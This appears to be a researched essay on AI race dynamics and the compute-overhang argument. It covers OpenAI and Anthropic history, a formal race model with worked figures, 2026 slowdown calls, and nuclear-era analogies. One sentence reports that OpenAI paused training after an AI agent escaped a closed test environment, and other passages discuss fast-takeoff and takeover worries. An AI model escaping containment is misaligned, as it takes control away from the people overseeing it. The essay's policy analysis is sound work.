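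Musk worried at least as much about who would control AI as about accidents. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his colleagues as saying he feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship". That fear can justify entering a race even if the new company is no better than its rival at preventing accidents. But the argument also requires a reason to trust the new company with the same power. Altman initially proposed that a board of five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology in unclear cases.

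OpenAI's founders began competing with DeepMind immediately. On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he asked Musk about raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February, Musk wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He wanted the company to work urgently and achieve something significant within six to nine months.

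In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is withheld in the archive warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy for the time being. Musk agreed. Part of the public case for OpenAI was that it would share its work widely, but its founders already expected to abandon that policy.

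A later plan shows how far people can take claims of inevitability. In *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙 summarizes Kevin Roose's reporting in The Atlantic on a 2017 proposal to auction rights to OpenAI's future AGI among governments. Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman reportedly reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it now and use the money. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to them that December that the plan would make an arms race worse. OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

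Amodei and Anthropic's other founders justified the company less by the need to be first than by safety researchers' need to work with powerful models. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race.

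In *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of which would push it to accelerate. He also asked why other labs would pay any attention to its safety work. Amodei has since answered that question with his account of the Race to the Top. In his 2026 essay, he adds that this approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, such a company could gain some influence while accelerating AI development less.

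### Whether the premises hold

The race argument assumes that a rival is close behind, which is much harder to show than that someone will eventually build dangerous AI. If the next developer were ten years away, staying out would give safety research and regulation ten more years. Dave Karpf, a historian of technology and politics, rejects inevitability altogether. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that new technologies develop in whichever direction is profitable, and that regulation changes which uses are profitable. Governments have also restricted technologies that some people badly wanted to develop, including biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans.

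For a single company in 2026, though, the premise is fairly strong. Several developers are within months of the leader, and none of them could stop the others by quitting. Anthropic cited its rivals' progress as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Altman had far less evidence of a close race in 2015, when he helped found OpenAI because he did not want Google to be first. Founding it made a close race more likely. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they did not trust it, and Musk started his own AI company after falling out with Altman. Together, the new companies made the field more crowded, even if each may have had good reasons for starting.

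If four companies each believe they are the safest, at least three are wrong. Outsiders can compare how companies test their current models and how well they protect them from theft, but have much less evidence about how each company would behave if it had a far more powerful system and a rival a few weeks behind.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced the industry. It committed on its own to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps across the industry. It is hard to know how much Anthropic contributed, since a government worried about AI might have asked for evaluators anyway. A company can also influence its rivals for the worse.

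Reuters reported an example of this in June 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, 2026). According to the story, when OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Four people familiar with the matter described Altman's order. Reuters concluded that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry.

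Anthropic had been holding back Claude at the time, partly to avoid speeding up the field. If the report is right, news of the project was enough to make a rival hurry, so a developer cannot avoid accelerating a race just by delaying its own release. The size of the effect is less clear, because OpenAI could hardly have built ChatGPT from nothing in two weeks. Most of the technology must already have existed, and the company might have released it a few months later anyway. No one knows how much releasing it a few months earlier would add to the risk.

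The rivalry has continued since. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. ARY News' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling the two chief executives' relationship "all-out war". The companies also raced to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic announced its confidential filing a week before OpenAI did. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) also traces a race toward ever more powerful models to the split between them.

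### A model of the race

The worked example treats each company's risk as fixed before the competition starts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how careful to be, knowing that it could lose the race by being careful.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The higher μ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners in determining who wins.

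A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

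s = μ / (en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Adding a third, no more reckless than the others, lowers every team's safety level to 2/3 and raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 33%. This happens because each team is now less likely to win, so it is harmed by its own carelessness less often, while the reward for getting ahead is the same.

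Information usually makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is e, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader is only 30% safe if the enmity is 1, and 60% safe if it is 0.5. The leader does use its lead to be safer, as the race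 argument requires, but a small lead does not add much safety.

There are exceptions. When capability and enmity are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to cut corners. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

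All the teams in the model have the same motives, so a defender of the race argument could object that a real company might refuse to cut safety whatever its rivals did. But that refusal would reduce its chance of winning. If μ = 2 and a completely safe team competes with one that chooses a safety level of 0.5, the safe team wins about 28% of the time instead of 50%. Improving the company's own safety therefore lowers p as well as s in the condition for useful entry, and a perfectly careful company may help very little because it rarely finishes first.

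The model also leaves out much of what Anthropic hopes to do. Teams in the model cannot publish safety methods, support regulation or prove to one another that they have slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and thought teams might also agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium. The model is good evidence that adding a well-meaning competitor can raise the risk, but it cannot show how large the effect is in the real AI industry, because nobody has measured μ or e.

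### Racing China

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to countries. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated AI research could soon turn it into superintelligence, which would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China. He also argued that safety required a lead, because a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage, while a two-month lead would leave it no margin. Aschenbrenner had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had an interest in people taking his forecast seriously.

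Amodei (2026) accepts part of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on China.

Critics doubt that the race exists in the form Aschenbrenner described. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence did not show China racing the United States to superintelligence. The Chinese government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan, for example, focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services. This evidence is not conclusive, because some Chinese companies say they are aiming for AGI and a government can change its plans. But American officials were wrong about the Soviet missile gap,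 and a claim about a rival country's intentions deserves checking before anyone accepts a large risk because of it.

A race can be close without a national crash program. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, an American halt of several years could let Chinese companies take the lead, even if the Chinese government cared mainly about factories. The gap would close more slowly if Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models, because a halt would leave them less to learn from.

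In the race model, persuading people that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction raises e, which can make disaster more likely. With two teams that do not know anyone's capability and μ = 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the probability of disaster from 0 to 50%. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, and each side can cite the other's speed as proof that it was right. The fear may still be justified, since authoritarian control of superintelligence could be terrible and very hard to reverse. But people who want to win for that reason should be especially worried about theft, as Aschenbrenner was, because a lead is worth little if the other side can steal the model.

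### The case for staying in

It can be right for a company to stay in a race that it was wrong to enter. In the original example, entry added 2 points to everyone's risk. Suppose 1.5 of those points would remain if the careful company quit, because its rival has already built the data centers and made promises to investors. The risk would then be 21.5% if the company quit and 20.5% if it stayed. This is probably the best argument that frontier developers have in 2026, and they can make it without showing that founding their companies was a good idea. However, accepting it rewards people for starting races, since anyone who has created a competitor can then say that leaving would make things worse.

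Racing may also prevent one group from controlling everything. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The race model counts only accidents, so it leaves out this benefit. A world with a single developer would have no race, but everyone would depend on that developer's good will, as Musk feared with DeepMind. The best number of competitors depends on whether accidents or concentrated power is the greater danger, and people who agree about every fact in the model can disagree about that.

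Some reasons for building AI have nothing to do with rivals. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gives the hope of a much better world as the first of its two reasons for building the technology. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will cure diseases, delaying it means more people will die of them, and a decision about when to build it should count those deaths. But these benefits are a reason to build AI at some point, and building it earlier is better only if the lives saved outweigh the added risk.

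### Developers ask to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI had publicly agreed by that night. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips these companies use, had spoken against slowing down.

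These statements weaken the claim that nothing can change the pace of AI. They also support the claim that a leading company has influence, though OpenAI had its own reasons. That month it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader, so Anthropic sacrificed less by calling for one than a company in fourth place would have.

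Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They want triple damages and a court order. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

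The suit gives some support to the premise that the race will continue, because companies that coordinate a slowdown may be breaking the law. But a legislature can change that law, so the obstacle is at least as much a reason to ask for an exemption as to keep racing. A developer that cites antitrust law to excuse its speed should be lobbying for that exemption.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, the delay is nearly half of a typical lead. That makes it the clearest evidence so far that a frontier developer will give up some of its lead for safety. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that training would otherwise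 have started in November, but they may be able to learn whether it starts in January and what Anthropic improved first.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei had previously called for 60 days, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Fourteen days may be the longest Anthropic can wait unless its competitors wait too. If so, competition has already cut its preferred wait by about three quarters, much as the race model would predict.

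Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier developers accept limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

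In 2015, Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In 2026, he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They argued that shared rules are needed to keep cautious labs from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". They thereby admitted that competition penalizes safety, which is the main mechanism in the race model.

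## The argument that going faster now prevents a sudden jump later

Even a developer with no rivals could use the overhang argument to defend moving fast. According to the argument, chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so AI capabilities would jump when development resumed, leaving safety researchers and governments little time to respond.

### What "overhang" means

The term did not originally involve a pause. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined computing power getting cheaper while the software for human-level intelligence proved extremely hard to write. By the time someone wrote it, there would be enough cheap hardware to run more AIs than there are people, perhaps at thousands of times the speed of human thought.

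*Taboo “compute overhang”* advises people to define the term or avoid it, because they now use it in so many ways. Its author asked friends what the term meant and got different answers. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The author thought this definition was useless, because with perfect algorithms very little hardware would be enough.

For judging a pause, the most useful meaning of "overhang" is unused capacity that a limit holds back. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, measures it by how far leading companies could quickly scale up their training runs if the rules allowed it. This differs from the total hardware in the world when AGI arrives, and confusing the two leads to mistakes later in the argument.

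### From Bostrom to Altman

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the idea as a reason to go slower. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, he argued that faster progress in hardware would bring AI sooner and let developers rely on brute force instead of understanding. It would also leave more spare hardware when AI arrived (a hardware overhang), which would speed up the takeoff and help small, less careful projects compete. He concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) listed a hardware overhang among the factors that bear on whether delaying superintelligence would make people safer.

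Altman's conclusion suited his company better. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces a passage in which Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. He expected short timelines to make coordination easier and to produce "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

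Bostrom and Altman both worried about hardware getting ahead of software. Either slowing hardware or speeding up software could address this, and OpenAI's business was the second. One reader of Altman's post wrote that they would not be surprised if the reasoning was a rationalization. Another pointed out that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on computing, so an AGI built soon might arrive with a large overhang anyway.

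But OpenAI did not use the argument to justify unlimited speed. In the same post, OpenAI said that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. A reader also noted that OpenAI had said it postponed GPT-4's release partly to avoid accelerating the field, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of reaching AGI as soon as possible.

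### A less useful pause or a harmful one

The weak form of the argument is that a three-year pause delays AI by less than three years, because developers make up some of the lost ground afterward. This is very likely true, but it only makes a pause less valuable. The strong form is that the pause leaves everyone in more danger than if it had never happened. Drawing on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* and AI Impacts, the strong form needs at least these premises:

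1. AI would not have become dangerous during the years of the pause.
2. The limit ends suddenly instead of loosening bit by bit.
3. Capabilities then catch up quickly with where they would have been.
4. Researchers learn much more about safety from models close to the dangerous level than from weaker ones.
5. The time lost near that level matters more than the time gained earlier.

Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence would take 24 months without a pause and 8 months after one. A three-year pause then adds 36 months early on and removes 16 months at the end. It does harm only if a late month is worth more than 36/16, or 2.25, early months. If the last stretch shrinks only to 20 months, a late month has to be worth more than nine early ones for the pause to do harm.

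The essay against overhang risk adds that many people who make the strong claim already expect takeoff to last only a couple of years. A pause would shorten that period much only if developers used up the whole overhang within months, which the essay calls unlikely.

### A three-year pause in numbers

A commenter on the essay estimated how big the jump could be. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics chip, was about four times as good as its predecessor at running AI models. Three more such generations during a three-year pause would make hardware 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times better for the same money. The commenter assumed that algorithms would improve at least as much, for another factor of 64. Spending on the largest training runs had been tripling every year, and if it only doubled each year, it would grow eightfold over the pause. Multiplying the three factors gives 64 × 64 × 8, or about 32,000.

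On these assumptions, developers would reach the same 32,000-fold increase in three years without a pause, so the pause only concentrates three years of growth into one step. The hardware factor is also too high, since Nvidia usually takes about two years to release a new generation. At that pace, hardware improves by a factor of 4<sup>1.5</sup>, or 8, in three years, and the total increase is 4,096-fold, or 16-fold per year.

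The essay's author replied that a pause would also slow the improvements. If companies can't train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips, fund research or build data centers, and fewer people enter the field. The last two columns of the table below use invented figures to illustrate how much this matters.

| Growth over three years | Commenter's figures | Slower chip releases | Investment falls | Investment falls sharply |
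|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 64 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| Spending | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 32,768 | 4,096 | 32 | 4 |
| Normal progress released at once | 3 years | 3 years | 15 months | 6 months |

How much a pause reduces investment depends on what it covers and how long it lasts. The commenter expected a cap on only the largest training runs. Companies would keep buying chips to run existing models, and hobbyists would keep finding ways to make those models faster. Another commenter thought this would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. The author asked whether companies would keep raising their spending through a ten-year pause. The commenters are probably closer to the truth about a short cap on the largest runs. A long, broad halt would discourage much more investment.

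### Whether developers could catch up

A company with 4,096 times the resources might not be able to use them immediately. AI Impacts describes two simple models of a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that pauses soon returns to it. In the other, the company resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. A very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth the size a year earlier, and a pause also cuts off the revenue and AI research tools that better models would have provided.

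What a company loses by pausing alone also depends on which of these two models is right. If it can soon return to the curve, it can regain most of its lead. If it resumes at the old rate, it stays behind, but there is no jump. So a developer can't consistently claim both that it would permanently lose its lead by pausing and that capabilities would jump back to the curve as soon as the pause ended, though it can still worry about what a rival does during the pause.

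A limit is most likely to cause a jump if it vanishes overnight, which could happen if it expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down or a government panicked about a foreign rival. AI Impacts suggests raising a ceiling on training gradually to avoid this. Companies could also break the limit before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which the time a lagging developer needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years of compliance. If that is right, inspectors have to detect cheating faster the longer a pause lasts.

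### Overhangs in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts looked for past cases in which something external interrupted a technology's progress and growth then returned to the old trend. It searched several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, and found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when someone first broke the record with a jet-powered car. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. The record then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Few people were trying to break it, and with more money someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

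Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but nobody had held them back. Their progress slowed because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. The United States did ban alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general improved and other countries kept producing alcohol. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though AI Impacts could not find good data on costs. People who want to deregulate nuclear power hope to make plants about ten times cheaper. Extending the 1960s trend to today would make them a million times cheaper, and AI Impacts knew of no advocate who predicted that.

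AI Impacts suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. When scientists resumed recombinant DNA experiments after a temporary halt in 1974, for instance, the rules were stricter than before. A ban also drives away investors and students, and it reduces demand for whatever the technology depends on. AI companies, for example, are among the biggest buyers of AI chips. Fast cars, by contrast, had almost no effect on the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them.

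One reader objected that AI may be unusual because its main bottleneck could be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, another proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The United States built few warships under them while aircraft kept improving, and by 1945 it had about eight times its prewar carrier strength. The author checked and found the data unreliable. Countries also build warships mainly in response to threats, and the United States would have built many carriers during a war with Japan with or without a treaty.

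AI's own recent history may be a better example. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the untapped capacity that existed before ChatGPT. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the internet held vast amounts of text for training. Once AI companies wanted these inputs, the world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between the beginning of 2022 and the spring of 2026. Unused inputs can therefore allow very fast growth, but no ban had created this overhang, and companies needed more than four years to use it.

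### Seven trillion dollars for chips

In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for building more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that this seemed to contradict what Altman had written a year earlier. More chips would bring AGI sooner and leave more hardware for a fast takeoff. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the full sum, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

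Some people defended the plan online, arguing that chips do not create an overhang if companies use them as soon as they are made, because developers can find problems as they scale up. One defender thought the plan was largely aspirational, and that any part that came true would have happened anyway. Critics answered that if a large stock of chips is dangerous, the obvious remedy is to make fewer of them.

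The first defense works if "overhang" means unused capacity. But Altman was worried about the speed of takeoff, which depends on how much hardware AGI could use when it arrives. That includes chips already in use, because a company can switch them from answering customers' questions to running AGI. If "overhang" includes those chips, his plan would have made the problem worse.

Altman may have changed his mind about overhangs, and Lovely wrote that it would be great to hear from him if so. The episode is good evidence that the argument had little influence on his decisions about hardware, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. People who don't sell chips have made it too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries about AI takeover, warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

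### Chips in 2026

By 2026 there was little idle AI hardware left. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are each investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers. Albergotti (2026) talked to frontier developers that spring and found that they still feared they had bought too little computing power, as he reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. According to Second Thoughts, AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months and demand was growing even faster. Even the rent for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips, which had been falling, began to rise sharply.

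This shortage supports part of Altman's reasoning, because companies that already use nearly every chip can't suddenly double their computing power. But a temporary ban on large training runs could make such a jump possible. Customers would probably rent many of the chips the ban freed, so few would sit idle. When the ban ended, developers could outbid those customers and use a much larger stock of chips for training.

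The 2026 figures can also be used to check the forum calculation. If capacity doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years, whereas the commenter's factors for hardware and spending multiply to 512. The comparison is rough because one training run can take a growing share of all chips. But 35-fold is the growth during a boom, and a pause would probably reduce it.

Algorithmic progress is more worrying. Second Thoughts reports that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold each year, which would be a factor of 1,000 in three years, well above the commenter's 64. Matching an old model cheaply is easier than building a better one, so the factor for new capabilities may be much smaller. Still, neither a chip shortage nor a cap on large training runs stops researchers from finding better algorithms, and AI systems could even do much of that research during the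 pause.

A shorter pause creates a smaller hardware overhang. Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks, and at the 2026 growth rate, capacity grows only about 15% in that time. A later pause might also create a smaller overhang, because many people expect AI to be using most of the world's advanced chip factories by 2030, after which capacity can't keep growing at its current rate.

### The best version and its opponents

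The argument is strongest when it concerns the timing of a pause. In 2026, Bostrom suggested that it would often be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He considered only the interests of people already alive, many of whom will die of old age or disease if AI comes late, and so found that even a high risk of catastrophe was often worth accepting. He also warned that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". Someone who gives more weight to future generations could reject his tolerance for risk and still agree that a pause is most useful near the end of development, when researchers have the dangerous system to work with.

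The danger of a jump depends on how risk changes with speed. Suppose developers need 12 months to cross a dangerous range of capabilities, with a 1% risk of disaster each month, for a total risk of about 11%. If they cross it three times as fast and the monthly risk also triples, the total stays at about 11%, because they spend only four months there. If the monthly risk instead rises ninefold, the total is about 31%.

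*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar point with a formal model. When computing power keeps growing, a company that pauses early can later pass through the more dangerous levels faster, which lowers its total risk as long as risk rises only in proportion to speed. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because a more dangerous model exists for longer. The overhang worry applies again if risk rises more than in proportion to speed. This is plausible, since laws and careful experiments take time however quickly the models improve, but nobody has measured it.

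Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the argument is bad even if there is no pause. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that keeping all the hardware busy would not guarantee gradual progress. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover much better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people. They see a lot of room for improvement because a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

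They also point out that training a model can take far more hardware than running it. When training ends, the company can use the same chips to run many copies. A reader of the AI Impacts essay estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight, which would allow about 1,250 copies. Racing ahead does not remove this kind of overhang. The resulting jump may be less sudden than it sounds, though, if each new model is only slightly better than the one already running on those chips.

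Their main objection is that building more AIs sooner does not teach people how to make AIs care about what their designers want. They call the inference from speed to safety practically a non sequitur. They also call Altman's use of it an excuse, and say his push for more chips showed that it was hollow. Developers can answer that they have learned useful things about safety from their most capable models, as OpenAI said in 2023. But that is a reason to study such models for longer, and building new ones faster leaves less time for that.

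The strong claim therefore applies best to a pause that caps only training, lasts for years, and then ends all at once. Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap in steps or by limiting chip production as well. A developer that opposes pauses because it fears an overhang should be willing to support one of those designs.

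## Historical cases that can be checked against what happened

Nobody can yet check whether racing or pausing makes advanced AI safer. Some older arguments are easier to judge, because historians and courts have since established what was true. This section covers four. Three were used to justify building the atomic bomb, building more nuclear missiles, and gambling with a fortune meant for charity. The fourth, made by the chemical company DuPont, was correct even though it served the company's interests.

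### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that his fellow refugee Leo Szilard had helped write. It warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, thought such a weapon was monstrous. But he reasoned that if Hitler got one, only the threat of retaliation in kind could stop him from using it, so he helped build a bomb, hoping that nobody would use one.

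The people who first made this argument had little to gain from it, and several had fled the regime they feared. Vested interests developed later with the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. In March 1945, James Byrnes, a senior White House official, warned Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed. By then, its leaders badly needed to produce a bomb to justify the spending.

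The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the start. American officials believed that the German project was well ahead of theirs, according to the historian Vince Houghton. The Nuclear Museum recounts that the Germans had in fact decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and never turned their research into a large industrial program. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team of soldiers and scientists called the Alsos mission into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how far Germany had got.

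In November 1944, the Alsos Mission captured papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* records that years later he called the evidence irrefutable and pointed out that the mission had found it eight months before the first American test.

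Work continued because the project's leaders had other reasons for wanting the bomb. Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer that the United States would now not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if it had such a weapon, it would use it. Japan was still fighting, and an invasion would have killed many people. In May 1943, the committee overseeing the project had already discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat published this only four decades later. Any of these might have been a good reason to continue, but a different reason had persuaded Rotblat to start work on the bomb.

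Rotblat had doubted whether he should be at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, since he arrived in early 1944. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned late that year that they had abandoned their project long before, he resigned and returned to England, as he explains in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

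Germany never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, so for more than two years the United States had almost no competitor in the race to build a bomb. This doesn't refute the 1939 argument, because even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb could justify a great deal. The bombing of Japan needed a separate justification, and historians still disagree about whether it had one.

American intelligence later made the opposite mistake. Houghton writes that the consensus put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Anyone who had learned from the German case to assume that rivals are far behind would have been badly wrong five years later.

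### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That autumn, it launched the first two artificial satellites. Many American politicians and military officers argued that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. If they were right, building more nuclear weapons would make war less likely, even though it looks dangerous, because it would convince Moscow that an attack could not succeed.

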